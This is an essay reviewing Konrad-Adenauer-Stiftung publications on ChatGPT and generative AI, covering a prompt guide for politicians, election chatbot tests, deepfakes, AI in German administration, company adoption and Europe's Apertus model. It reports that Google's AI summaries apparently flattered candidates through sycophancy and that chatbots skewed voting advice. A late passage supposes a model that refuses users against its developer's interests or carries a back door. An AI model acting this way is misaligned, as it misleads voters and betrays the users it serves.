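# The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

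## The foundation and its advice on using ChatGPT in politics and public administration

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) is a German political foundation close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the country's main centre-right party. It is named after Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor and a founder of the CDU, and its roots go back to 1955. The other large German parties have similar foundations, which run seminars, award scholarships, keep offices abroad and publish research. KAS is legally an association separate from the party. It gets most of its money from public budgets, mainly the federal one, and may not campaign for the CDU. Parties may not use its prompt guide as election advertising, for instance, according to the guide's imprint. The foundation and the party remain close in personnel, and the foundation's chair, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, led the CDU from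 2018 to 2021.

On its topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, KAS takes the position that AI should serve people, fundamental rights and democratic control should hold, regulation should be proportionate, and Europe needs its own technological capabilities. Few people in German politics would object to these principles. More specific claims appear in signed publications, which differ in standing. "Analysen & Argumente" (in English "Facts and Findings") is a numbered series of short policy papers, and "Monitor" consists of briefings on current developments. KAS employees write such papers as the foundation's experts, but outside authors also write for KAS, as with the prompt guide. An interview records only the views of the guest, such as an interpreter, a lawyer or a hospital manager.

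Most of this material concerns large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they write answers, summaries or program code by repeating that step. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is built on such models. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce new text, images, sound, video or code. The European Union's AI Act grades duties by risk. It prohibits a few uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and imposes few duties on the rest. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. The KAS topic page classes every existing system as "weak AI", specialised in clearly defined tasks and reliable within them. That description suits a spam filter better than ChatGPT, which people use for both speeches and software and which sometimes makes things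 up.

The main publications are these, together with one essay that a KAS employee published elsewhere:

- March 2024: the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Political Prompt Engineering* (2024), a guide for politicians.
- First half of 2024: Chumtong (2024), in *AI in the think tank World*, an essay in the Cambodian journal *CamEd Business Review*.
- May 2024: Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz (2024), in *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections*, a Monitor paper.
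- December 2024: Hübner (2024), in *Mehr Handlungsfähigkeit für die öffentliche Verwaltung mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, no. 538 of Analysen & Argumente.
- 2025: *3 Jahre ChatGPT – eine Zwischenbilanz*, the collection of analysis and interviews on ChatGPT's first three years, with an emphasis on the European economy.
- 2026: Pinto (2026), in *Practical Artificial Intelligence for Political Parties*, a manual that KAS published with the University of Cape Town.

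### The prompt guide

Bendix Hügelmann, who runs a political consultancy in Hamburg, wrote the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung guide for volunteers and professionals in politics and assumes no technical knowledge. He compares writing a prompt, the instruction a user types, to placing an order. A prompt needs at least context and a task, and without context the result is generic. In his example, the context is "I am a directly elected member of parliament from Hamburg," and the task is to outline a speech for the Day of German Unity.

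Hügelmann advises users to put the verb first, split complex jobs into several prompts and ask follow-up questions. For longer texts he recommends a checklist called COSTAR: context, objective, style, tone, audience and response, meaning the output format. He explains only the first five, but the sixth appears in his example, a speech on climate change. He also suggests assigning the system a role, for instance by requesting a speech on right-wing extremism from the perspective of someone affected by it. This is harmless as a drafting exercise, but it would be a fabrication if a politician delivered the speech as testimony, and the guide doesn't warn about that here.

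In one of Hügelmann's examples, the prompt told Google's Gemini to act as the office manager of a Bundestag member and write a briefing for a committee meeting, but did not name the committee or its agenda. Gemini returned a template with empty brackets, and Hügelmann concludes that people must still do the substantive work for now. But the prompt broke his own rule about context, and a human office manager could not have written the briefing from it either. In another example, ChatGPT wrote an Instagram caption on digital technology in schools. Asked what politicians had neglected, it accused them of investing too little and lacking a clear strategy, but gave no figures that a reader could check. It also used "Schüler:innen", a gender-neutral form that the CDU opposes in official language, so a CDU press officer who posted the caption unread would have made an unintended political statement.

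Hügelmann reviews eight tools. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot handle text, and ChatPDF answers questions about an uploaded document. ElevenLabs turns text into speech and, for paying users, imitates their own voice. Canva Magic Media, Adobe Firefly and PlaygroundAI make images. He briefly notes each tool's limits. For example, he writes that tiny changes to a Canva prompt can greatly alter the image, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that ElevenLabs' stock voices already sound overused because they appear in so many short videos.

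Hügelmann's warnings are the most durable part of the guide. The free ChatGPT of the time made up answers when asked about an election held after its training data ended. Gemini pointed to online sources, but those could also be wrong, so he advises users to check them. He also advises against entering sensitive personal data, because free services take users' data in exchange, and OpenAI trains on conversations unless the user objects. Output may reproduce copyrighted text or pictures, and he cites the suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training. He is sternest about images. He thinks the line between information and propaganda disappears altogether once anyone can generate a picture of any situation, real or not. He recommends transparency but doesn't specify which uses a politician should disclose, or how.

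Some technical statements are now out of date. The guide describes a free version running on GPT-3.5, with knowledge that stops in September 2021. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and chatbots now search the web. Hügelmann also writes that data is deleted after 30 days if the user switches off training. OpenAI separated the two settings soon afterwards, so users can refuse training and still keep their history. The remark about malformed hands in generated pictures is also dated. Hügelmann's explanation of text-to-image systems was already out of date in March 2024. It attributes them to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. By then the leading image generators mostly used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step.

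The central advice still applies, and Pinto repeats it two years later for parties in South Africa: AI can help with long documents, questions and first drafts, but users should review all output before accepting it, and they remain responsible for the result.

### An employee's own experience

Jason Chumtong advised on AI policy in Berlin from 2019 before he became a KAS country director. He calls ChatGPT a personal assistant and not yet a friend. He divides think tank work into research, policy development, advocacy, education and networking, and observes that nearly all of it involves writing, so a text generator suits this work. Users only have to describe what they want, without a special interface and without following a fixed sequence of steps. He calls this the "open sea approach" because users get a few suggestions and must explore the rest alone.

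He argues that telling staff not to copy and paste does little to protect intellectual property, because outsiders cannot see how closely a model rephrases existing texts. He also worries about an echo chamber that is harder to notice than the one on social media. Even an innocent request such as "make my text sound more professional" may pull a text towards phrases that everyone already uses, and the risk grows when the user asks for background on a political question.

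The essay offers little evidence. Chumtong gives no example of ChatGPT saving time or getting an answer wrong. He follows his own advice on disclosure by acknowledging in the last line that ChatGPT "enhanced" the text. Yet the essay credits the 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* to a man named "Michelle Mitchel", when its author is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Readers cannot tell whether Chumtong, an editor or ChatGPT made the error, and disclosing the use of AI still leaves them to check the text themselves.

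### Chatbots on elections

Checking matters most where a wrong answer has consequences, as in elections. The tests of 2025 and 2026 used voters' questions, so they are more relevant to a party office's research than to its speechwriting. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Gardner (2026) presented interim results from the largest test, an American one, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The firm Dewey Digital put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI services, covering candidates in 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote contained an outdated or wrong fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

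On voting questions, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten, Copilot in one in four and Anthropic's Claude in one in three. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the web interface gave comparable results. The seven services supplied about 1.57 million citations for some 152,000 answers, roughly ten each. The fault that Hügelmann traced to old training data therefore persists even though its original cause no longer applies, and a list of sources doesn't prove that an answer is right. Of the Spanish voting answers, 32% were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English, so the English error rates may not apply to German.

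Dutch and German tests found that chatbots can give skewed voting advice, a problem that fact-checking does not catch. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice tools. According to its *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Most people do not yet ask chatbots for such advice. In a survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

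In Germany, the organisation AlgorithmWatch examined the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Reuter (2026) reported in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* that the organisation sent almost 4,500 queries in July 2026 about the September elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania and Berlin. Questions about parties and candidates produced a summary in 40 to 50% of cases, while questions about polls never did. Nearly half the links led to fewer than ten sources, and YouTube, which Google owns, was over-represented. The summaries often presented candidates' positions favourably. AlgorithmWatch suspects sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Google replied that it designs these features to be neutral and objective.

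AlgorithmWatch did not measure error rates, and its explanation for the flattering tone is a guess. The finding is still relevant to the advice to politicians, because it is harder for an office to notice that an accurate summary is slightly too kind to a candidate, perhaps its own, than to check a date against the electoral authority's website. Hügelmann hardly covers this problem, and Chumtong's concern about echo chambers is closer to it.

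### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic. Gehringer and colleagues collected cases from 2023 and early 2024 and found that people used deepfakes mainly to discredit opponents, but also for advertising with the depicted politician's consent. Shortly before Slovakia's vote in September 2023, a candidate appeared to discuss election fraud in a forged recording. In Bangladesh, a forged video announced a candidate's withdrawal. In New Hampshire, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged voters to stay away from the primary and may have reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people.

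The three authors consider the cases in Slovakia and Bangladesh particularly significant because of their timing. They borrow the idea of a "decisional checkpoint" from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, meaning a short period before a decision when a lie can do damage because there is no time left to refute it. They add that local elections may be especially vulnerable, because a forger can reach a larger share of the voters and candidates get less media attention to help them respond.

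Even so, the paper concludes that no deepfake had decided an election. It says two had a measurable effect, one in Slovakia and one in Turkey, where a presidential candidate withdrew after the release of alleged pornographic material. How this effect was measured is unclear, since the paper also says that no method for assessing such effects exists yet. Its main argument is about the cumulative effect of many fakes. If anything could be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". AfD politicians and supporters did something like this when they claimed that pictures of large demonstrations against racism were AI-generated. The argument is plausible, but the support for it consists of such episodes and of surveys in which more than 70% of respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States said deepfakes concerned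 them. The surveys do not show that people have stopped believing true reports.

The German cases in the paper are mostly fraud and pornography, and few are political. The best known is a fake video from late 2023, made by activists, in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appears to call for a ban on the far-right AfD. The platforms left it up until a court ordered its removal three months later. The paper recommends a code of conduct for parties and media, units that can respond to last-minute fakes, better detection and lessons in schools. It also reports studies in which labels marking AI content did not stop people from believing and sharing it. This weakens the case for disclosure as a defence against forgers, though politicians who follow Hügelmann's advice to be open about AI still give voters useful information.

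The paper predicted that the influence of deepfakes on elections would grow, calling this "only a matter of time". The elections of 2024 did not bear out the worst fears. Diálogo Político (2025), a KAS publication for Latin America, noted that deepfakes had featured in every election that year but fell short of "apocalyptic expectations". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal FDP, found no direct influence of AI on the outcomes of elections in India, Mexico and South Africa, but found that AI makes false content quicker to spread and harder to verify. KAS's media programme in Johannesburg sounded more alarmed, calling disinformation the "digital plague of our time" in its introduction to the foundation's *AI-generated disinformation in Europe and Africa*. The 2024 elections support the less alarmed view of AI's effect on results, but they cannot settle the argument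 about slow damage to trust, which would not show up in the result of any single election.

### AI in public offices

Hübner also begins with trust, specifically in the state's ability to get things done. Procedures are slow, the law is complicated, budgets are tight and authorities lack staff, with demographic change making recruitment harder. Citizens notice the effects when they wait for an identity card, and increasingly in asylum cases, overloaded courts and permits for large infrastructure projects. Hübner fears that people who see laws carried out late or not at all will also lose confidence in democracy. AI is attractive because it could free scarce employees from routine work.

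The most common use in late 2024 was the chatbot that answers citizens' standard questions at any hour, in plain German or another language. Other assistants help officials with research, drafting and summaries. These include F13 in Baden-Württemberg, LLMoin in Hamburg and NRW.Genius in North Rhine-Westphalia, and they are the systems in the paper most similar to ChatGPT. Many of the other systems sort or recognise things. In Hesse, AI sorts tax appeals so that staff can concentrate on the difficult ones. In the courts, OLGA categorises pleadings in mass litigation such as the diesel cases, and JANO anonymises documents. Police forces use AI to analyse vehicle images and handwriting, and to search seized data for evidence of child abuse.

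This list shows that German authorities have the tools, but gives little indication of how well they work. Hübner gives no figures for hours saved or errors made, and mostly describes what the systems are supposed to do. He acknowledges that temporary pilot projects still predominated and that AI was not yet a "game changer". He blames the lack of a suitable framework rather than the technology or unwilling staff, and asks for simpler compliance with the AI Act and for European suppliers in sensitive areas. He bases this diagnosis on "first experiences" without saying whose. Elsewhere he concedes that AI depends on the general digitalisation of the administration. Gaps there would hold AI back even under simpler rules.

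Hübner expects AI to encourage municipalities to pool their tasks, since it makes little sense for every small town to keep its own staff for applications that software can handle from anywhere. He thinks virtual town halls or smartphone services may become the norm. He welcomes the efficiency and asks what will become of "Bürgernähe", the closeness of an authority to its citizens, and of the division of labour in Germany's federal system. He leaves the question open, partly because he uses "Bürgernähe" in two senses. It can mean that the office is easy to reach, as when a chatbot explains a form in Turkish at midnight, or that a clerk in the next street knows the town and can use discretion. Pooling would strengthen the first at the expense of the second, and residents who cannot or will not deal with the state through a smartphone would feel that loss first.

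## Why German firms have been slower than private users to adopt ChatGPT

German authorities had many AI tools by late 2024, but most of their projects were temporary pilots. German companies were not much further along a year later, according to *3 Jahre ChatGPT* (2025) by Leonie Mader, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's adviser on AI. She argues that private users in Germany took to ChatGPT quickly, while firms mostly experimented with it. Private users can use whatever they find handy, but a company needs something reliable, legally safe and profitable. Mader concludes that ChatGPT fits badly with what she calls institutionalised structures, meaning routines, laws, rules and business models. She sees an opportunity for European suppliers, which could sell firms a language model that fits better or adapt an American one for them.

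The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung makes the same case in a shorter paper in its Facts and Findings series. The paper's English summary, *Three years of ChatGPT*, advises Europe against building a late copy of ChatGPT and recommends models that are more transparent, more reliable and better suited to particular sectors.

The first part of the volume reviews surveys of use and then presents six specialists on technology, economics, work, regulation and sustainability. The second part opens with Mader's chapter on business models, which contains most of the argument. Interviews follow with five people who use language models in their work: a doctoral researcher in bioinformatics, a project leader at an insurer, a conference interpreter, a developer at a public broadcaster and a trauma surgeon. The interviews illustrate how much occupations differ, but five are too few to establish what is typical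 of the German economy. Marvin Schulz, a CDU member of the Bundestag, wrote the closing essay.

### Who uses it

In early 2023, a tenth of Germans in one survey had tried ChatGPT, and 3% used it regularly. For 2025, Mader cites a YouGov survey in which about 39% of respondents used ChatGPT or another chatbot weekly and 17% daily, though she doesn't say whether the first figure includes the second. The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, found that 96% of people aged 16 to 19 had used generative AI at some point, compared with 18% of those aged 60 to 69. Users are also more often male and somewhat better educated than the population as a whole, while income matters less.

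Mader cites studies by the consultancies Deloitte and PwC that put the share of companies using generative AI at between 23 and 48%. ChatGPT use is more common among firms with more than 250 employees and among those that have already digitised their processes. Firms in information technology and knowledge-intensive services use it more than most manufacturers. Companies usually use it for writing texts, answering customers, marketing and programming.

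The wide range, from 23 to 48%, suggests that the studies measured different things. Britta Matthes, who leads a research group on changing occupations at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, explains in her interview why such figures are unreliable. Many company owners who say they use AI turn out to have just an experiment or a tool that was easy to introduce. Surveys of employees, on the other hand, undercount AI use because people don't notice the AI working in the background, for instance in the software that processes their travel expenses. Matthes's team therefore asks only about tools that people use knowingly, such as those for editing text and images.

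The company figures date from 2024 and 2025, and use has grown quickly elsewhere since then. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 40% of the British public had used a language model, and a 2026 survey in which 58% had done so and 35% used one at least weekly. Germany's 39% from a year earlier does not look low in comparison, although the survey questions differed. Mader is right that Germans' private use of AI does not match their reputation for being slow and sceptical about it.

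In the volume, Mader overstates the number of messages sent through ChatGPT each week by a factor of a thousand. She writes that 700 million people send "18 Billionen", which is 18 trillion in English and would mean about 25,700 messages per user. She took the number from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. Its opening lines, quoted in National Review, give 18 billion, or about 26 messages per user. The Harvard Gazette (2025) gives 2.6 billion a day, which comes to roughly the same weekly total. The error is probably a mistranslation, since the English "billion" is *Milliarde* in German. Her statement that 10% of the world's population had adopted ChatGPT is also wrong, since the study's figure is for adults, but neither error affects her argument.

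Mader also reports from the same study that 70% of ChatGPT use is private, and takes this as a sign that the technology has not fully arrived in companies. But OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* states that the study covers only consumer plans. It leaves out business subscriptions and software that companies build on OpenAI's models through a programming interface (API). Mader mentions the missing API traffic in an endnote but draws no conclusion from it. If an insurer's staff used GPT models all day through an internal program, that use would not appear in the data. The 70% figure therefore describes how people use their personal accounts and gives little indication of how much companies use the technology.

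### The technology and the product

Mader distinguishes between language models in general and ChatGPT as one company's product. She lists three technical constraints that no provider can remove. All models need some data, computing capacity and energy. They sometimes produce false statements because they work with probabilities. They are also selective because they learn from digital data, which capture only part of reality.

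The seven product properties are different, because the provider chooses them. Mader mainly draws a contrast with Apertus, the open language model that Swiss researchers released in 2025.

| Product property | ChatGPT, according to Mader | Her alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Training process and source code are closed | Apertus is open, so firms know what they are buying |
| Copyright | OpenAI faces lawsuits | Apertus respected authors' rights from the start |
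| Computing capacity | Very high | Smaller models need less, and very small ones run on a user's own device |
| Energy source | Nuclear power | Apertus and China rely more on renewables |
| Specification | One large model for every purpose | Small models for particular tasks |
| Pricing | Firms pay for each access, which makes costs hard to predict | Other providers charge per user |
| Data protection | Firms need a special plan to keep their data out of training | Other providers guarantee this by default |

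The list is a useful guide for buyers, but not every entry is sound. The energy entry presents a plan as current practice. Elsewhere in the volume, Mader writes that nuclear plants are supposed to power data centres that OpenAI will build with the chipmaker Nvidia. The pricing entry describes the API, but in 2025 OpenAI sold its ordinary business subscriptions per user.

Mader's division between the two lists is also not quite right. All language models make mistakes, but how many they make and how readily they respond with "I don't know" depend partly on the provider. For this reason, Jörg Pfeiffer, who develops AI tools at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), tests competing models. In 2025 he found that GPT-5 sometimes edited texts very well and sometimes badly, and his newsroom preferred Claude. Suppliers can therefore compete on accuracy, which helps Mader's case, but Claude's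 supplier, Anthropic, is also an American company.

Openness also matters less to some users than the list implies. Dennis Gankin is a doctoral researcher at ETH Zürich, where researchers helped to develop Apertus. Asked how Apertus differs from ChatGPT, he said he cares most about how well a model works, and he praised OpenAI's models and Claude for programming. He would want a model like Apertus, running on the university's own servers, only if he had to process personal data, which his university and laboratory forbid him to give to ChatGPT.

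### Fear or good judgment

Mader is answering a common view in German business commentary that language models are progress and that anyone who resists them has not understood the technology. Peter Buxmann put it bluntly in a 2025 *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article whose title translates as "Fear, excuses, waiting". He wrote that many decision-makers let fears and cognitive biases guide them when they should act boldly.

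Mader replies that an existing rule may protect something of value, and an existing routine may be the best way to do the job. A firm that holds back may have concluded that the technology offers nothing new or that its errors are too dangerous, as with wrong recommendations in health care. She wants policymakers to examine which rules to adapt and where deregulation would do damage.

This is a fair answer to a sweeping charge, but it doesn't establish whether managers hold back more often from fear or from prudence, and adoption surveys don't separate the two. The interviews provide some evidence. Pfeiffer's caution is easy to defend, because a broadcaster that airs false news loses credibility, which he considers its most important asset. Christian Bergmann, a surgeon at Ulm University Hospital, isn't hesitant and would like to use language models much more than he is allowed to. The fear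 Matthes finds is among employees. Some worry that a machine will learn from them and then outperform them, and others dislike systems that measure how long they take to replace a part. She recommends training and clear rules on storing and deleting data.

### What a better product would not change

Mader infers from the gap between private and business use, and from employees' use of private AI accounts at work, that product properties are usually what hold firms back. A technical constraint alone could produce the same gap, which weakens the inference. Someone planning a holiday can tolerate a wrong opening time, but an insurer or a newsroom has to check every statement, which costs money. Mader also observes that computers spread in much the same way, first through private use and private initiative. Companies may simply take longer to adopt any new technology.

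Two comparisons also count against the idea that an American product suits German institutions particularly badly. If it did, American firms should be far ahead. Mader gives no figures for them, but *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that only a quarter of American employees said at the end of 2025 that they often used AI for work. Mader also reports that Germany has more developers using OpenAI's API than any other country outside the United States. These developers build OpenAI's models into other software, and much of that work is presumably commercial.

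Matthes names obstacles that concern firms' data and machines rather than ChatGPT's design. Some firms still manage their warehouses with paper lists or tables that staff fill in by hand, so no algorithm can warn them that a spare part is running low. Others have digital data, but their machines come from different manufacturers and can't exchange it. Buying everything from one manufacturer would solve this, but a machine that predicts its own faults is worthwhile only with a maintenance contract, which Matthes thinks may be a better business for the manufacturer than for a small workshop. Firms are also reluctant to pool data, since a small engineering office that shares its digitised knowledge may be giving away its advantage over competitors. She therefore suggests data alliances with careful rules.

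Much of this concerns AI in factories and warehouses. A language model that drafts emails needs neither sensors nor shared data, so the obstacles Matthes describes explain little about why an office doesn't use ChatGPT for letters. They matter more when a firm wants a model to work with its own records. Matthes does see systematic use at health insurers, banks, law firms, and transcription and translation agencies, which fits this reading because they all work mainly with text.

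The hospital faces both kinds of obstacle. Bergmann uses ChatGPT to write emails and letters of recommendation and to compare surgical guidelines, but he must not enter patient data, and his clinic has no licensed model on a local server. He wants one mainly for discharge letters, in which doctors record the diagnosis, treatment, complications and next steps. Most of these letters are repetitive, and he believes a model could save a lot of time for talking to patients. So far, this matches Mader's argument, because the technology suits the task but the product's data protection is inadequate for it.

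But Bergmann adds that patient data in practically all German hospitals are scattered across systems that don't communicate, and that his American partners have the same problem. Staff usually have to extract the information by hand. A secure European model would remove the first obstacle but not this one, unless the hospital used it only to transcribe recorded conversations. The law is a further obstacle. Rolf Schwartmann, a law professor in Cologne, points out in his interview that private individuals may ask ChatGPT for a diagnosis, but a doctor who did so would break two rules, because ChatGPT is not an approved medical device and doctors have to make diagnoses themselves. A better product could obtain approval, but the second rule would still apply.

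The insurer ERGO is the volume's best example of adaptation. Antonia Schiller, who leads the company's ERGO GPT project, calls insurance one of the most heavily regulated industries in Germany. ERGO could not use public tools because its staff handle highly sensitive data, so it built ERGO GPT, an internal program based on OpenAI models that it obtains through Microsoft. It opened the program to employees in Germany in May 2024, and Schiller says more than 60% of the workforce use it daily. She gives no figure for time saved, but ERGO's case shows that a strictly regulated German company can use American models widely once it builds a suitable product around them.

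ERGO plans to invest around 130 million euros in its generative AI platform by 2030. The group did not have to train a model, but it pays for licences, software development, links to its existing systems, hardware and staff, and it runs workshops and prompt-writing competitions to teach employees to use the platform. A private ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 23 euros a month in October 2025. Small firms can afford the subscription but not such a platform, which helps to explain why large companies are ahead.

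For the broadcaster BR, the main burden of using AI is the staff time it takes. Language models shorten news items, for example to under a minute for radio, and editors check and revise every draft. BR needed staff who understand both the technology and editorial work, and it has to repeat its tests whenever providers update their models. New tools must meet data protection rules, the staff council has a say in each step, and an ethics board and an advisory board approve major decisions. Pfeiffer warns that AI takes more time than it saves when a draft contains errors of fact or style. A supplier could reduce the error rate and simplify data protection, but editors would still read every text and the staff council would still want to discuss the tool.

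### Effects on jobs

Matthes says she hardly ever sees AI used to replace people. In manufacturing it mostly supports workers, for instance by showing them where a fault may have occurred, and full automation is rare. Her evidence comes from standardised surveys, factory visits and interviews. Some employers hope AI will ease the shortage of skilled workers, and one company she mentions used it to employ people with disabilities in jobs they could not otherwise have done.

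The interpreter Johannes Hampel says business is collapsing for colleagues who translate specialist and everyday texts in writing, because AI produces the translation quickly and a person only has to correct it. His own income from interpreting has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared, because clients value personal trust and confidentiality. Hampel offers no figures and is describing other people's trade, but translation agencies are also among the few businesses where Matthes sees systematic use. The Apertus researcher Imanol Schlag says a digital agency can now produce a marketing campaign for a tenth of the cost, because it needs no locations, models or camera operator.

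These accounts are compatible with what Matthes saw. Many translators, models and camera operators work freelance, so an agency can give them fewer assignments without dismissing anyone, and a researcher who visits it meets only the people who still work there. A researcher touring a factory also wouldn't see that the company had stopped recruiting beginners. Researchers would have to look at orders, freelance incomes and new hires to find such losses.

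In 2025 Matthes saw few German firms using AI systematically, and a firm that is still experimenting has had little opportunity to replace anyone. But Büchel and Engler (2025) report in *Generative KI* that a growing number of German job advertisements already ask for experience with generative AI.

Retirement could further hide the effect on employment. Aljoscha Burchardt of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) expects many experienced employees to retire in the coming years, taking with them their knowledge of customers, procedures and the interpretation of laws. He wants firms to use AI to pass this knowledge on, but warns that people who always let ChatGPT find the disputed points in a document will eventually lose the ability to do it themselves. A firm that follows his advice might keep its expertise while filling fewer of the vacant posts.

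## What Europe should build to compete with American and Chinese models

ERGO and Bayerischer Rundfunk both rely on American models. Christian Hübner, who wrote the paper on AI in public offices, had asked earlier whether Germany could offer anything of its own. His study *KI-Entwicklung im Systemwettbewerb* describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China in which Germany risks falling behind. The imprint gives the year 2023, but Hübner consulted two of his sources on 9 January 2024, so it cannot have appeared before then. A short English summary, *AI Development and Systemic Rivalry*, adds that the rivalry creates opportunities for German developers.

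### Germany in the rankings

Hübner compares countries through five indices, each of which measures something different.

| Index | What it measures | Germany's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Technology Tracker (Australian Strategic Policy Institute) | The most-cited tenth of research articles in six fields relevant to security | Fourth in chip design and production, outside the top five in the other fields |
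| TRAIN (Fletcher School, Tufts University) | Data, access to data, capital and innovation in 25 countries | Fifth |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | How well 193 governments could use AI in public services | Eighth |
| Global AI Index (Tortoise Media) | Talent, infrastructure, research and investment in 62 countries | Eighth overall, sixth for generative AI |
| Global Computing Index (IDC, Tsinghua University and others) | Computing capacity and its use in 15 countries | Fourth |

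The United States leads every index except the Australian one, where China comes first in four of the six fields. Hübner concludes that Germany is among the leading AI nations, strong in basic research but weaker than Britain, Japan, South Korea or Canada at turning research into products.

The rankings don't show how far apart countries are, however. Germany ranks fourth for computing, yet Hübner writes that its capacity hardly matters beside the American market and that the gap is growing. Some of the indices also have little to do with building language models. China ranks only 16th for government readiness, for example, partly because many rural households lack internet access. The study also includes a more telling estimate, that 73% of all published large language models came from the United States, 15% from China and 12% from everywhere else.

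Carolin Häussler, a member of the Expert Commission for Research and Innovation, which advises Germany's federal government, was blunter in February 2024. She said in a press release distributed by the science news service idw that Germany and the EU were not leading in large language models. By her definition, Europe has technological sovereignty if it can develop the technology itself, or buy and use it without depending on one side. Several competing foreign suppliers might therefore be enough.

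### Data, chips and quantum computers

German developers cannot match American budgets, so Hübner suggests they seek an advantage in German-language data. He wants politicians to bring the relevant organisations together and identify which public data developers could use. But openly published data is also available to OpenAI and Google, so an advantage could come only from data that others cannot get. Hübner later moved in this direction in *KI-Robotik als Wettbewerbsvorteil* (2025), which proposes that industrial data from Germany and Europe should primarily benefit local developers of AI robots.

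Hübner describes a chip supply chain with several bottlenecks. American companies dominate design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes over 90% of high-performance chips. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs lenses that very few firms, including Germany's Zeiss, can produce. The US government uses its position in this chain to keep advanced chips from China. Hübner supports foreign investment in German factories, but wants lower taxes, faster permits and better infrastructure to replace subsidies in the long run.

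He had high hopes for Intel in Magdeburg and for TSMC and Infineon in Dresden. Intel postponed its factory in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025. TSMC and its partners are building theirs for the car industry and other manufacturers, and its chips will have much coarser structures than those used to train language models. The Dresden factory may protect German carmakers from shortages, but it won't give a German AI company more computing power.

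His third recommendation is to support one promising type of quantum computer in addition to general research. A conventional bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit can be in a combination of both states. Hübner expects this to speed up the training of generative AI considerably, but he cites no source. He also writes that it is completely open which design will prevail, so it is hard to know which one the state should support. Quantum computing may deserve public money for research into materials and medicines, but it is a weak way to compete with ChatGPT.

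### Apertus and public computing power

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, makes the best case for public computing power in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's 2025 volume. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September of that year. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The team trained it on the Alps supercomputer in Lugano with about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. They ignored some tokens when calculating the model's errors so that Apertus would not memorize whole passages.

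Schlag says that a model's performance is more closely tied to the amount of computation used to train it than to anything else. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On a fixed budget, developers have to balance the size of the model against the amount of text, using "scaling laws" that researchers derive from many training runs. Schlag puts the leading models at ten times the size of Apertus.

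Unlike Hübner, he thinks data matter less than people once assumed. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This works when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution must be 2027, but it doesn't work well for a summary. German text may therefore still be valuable for official letters but add little to a model's ability to calculate or program.

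He also doesn't think Europe lacks expertise. The American companies may have some unpublished tricks, but he sees nothing magical in their laboratories. As evidence, he cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months. He estimates that open projects are generally about six months behind closed ones, and he expects that better hardware will soon allow public institutions to do what only large companies could do two years earlier.

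Apertus itself was further behind than that. Schlag compares it with Meta's Llama 3, which came out in April 2024, almost a year and a half earlier. This result is respectable for a public project that set itself strict rules on data, but it doesn't show that universities can keep up with the leading companies.

Schlag also gives political reasons for building a model of one's own. Chinese models tend to portray China favourably, and he expects such bias to increase. A model might one day refuse to help a user whose work conflicts with the interests of its developer or the developer's government, or it might contain a back door. The Apertus team therefore published the charter it used to shape the model's behaviour.

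### Small models, capital and energy

Aljoscha Burchardt of the research centre DFKI doubts that Europe should join this race. In 2025 the European Commission announced "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres. Burchardt calls these and other data centres an economic stimulus programme for "Nvidia und Beton" (Nvidia and concrete). He does not think building them is wrong in itself, but says a data centre is not technological leadership. He says Europe also needs data, talent, customers, and a network of firms and researchers. Without them, he argues, it will imitate the Americans a few years later and do it worse.

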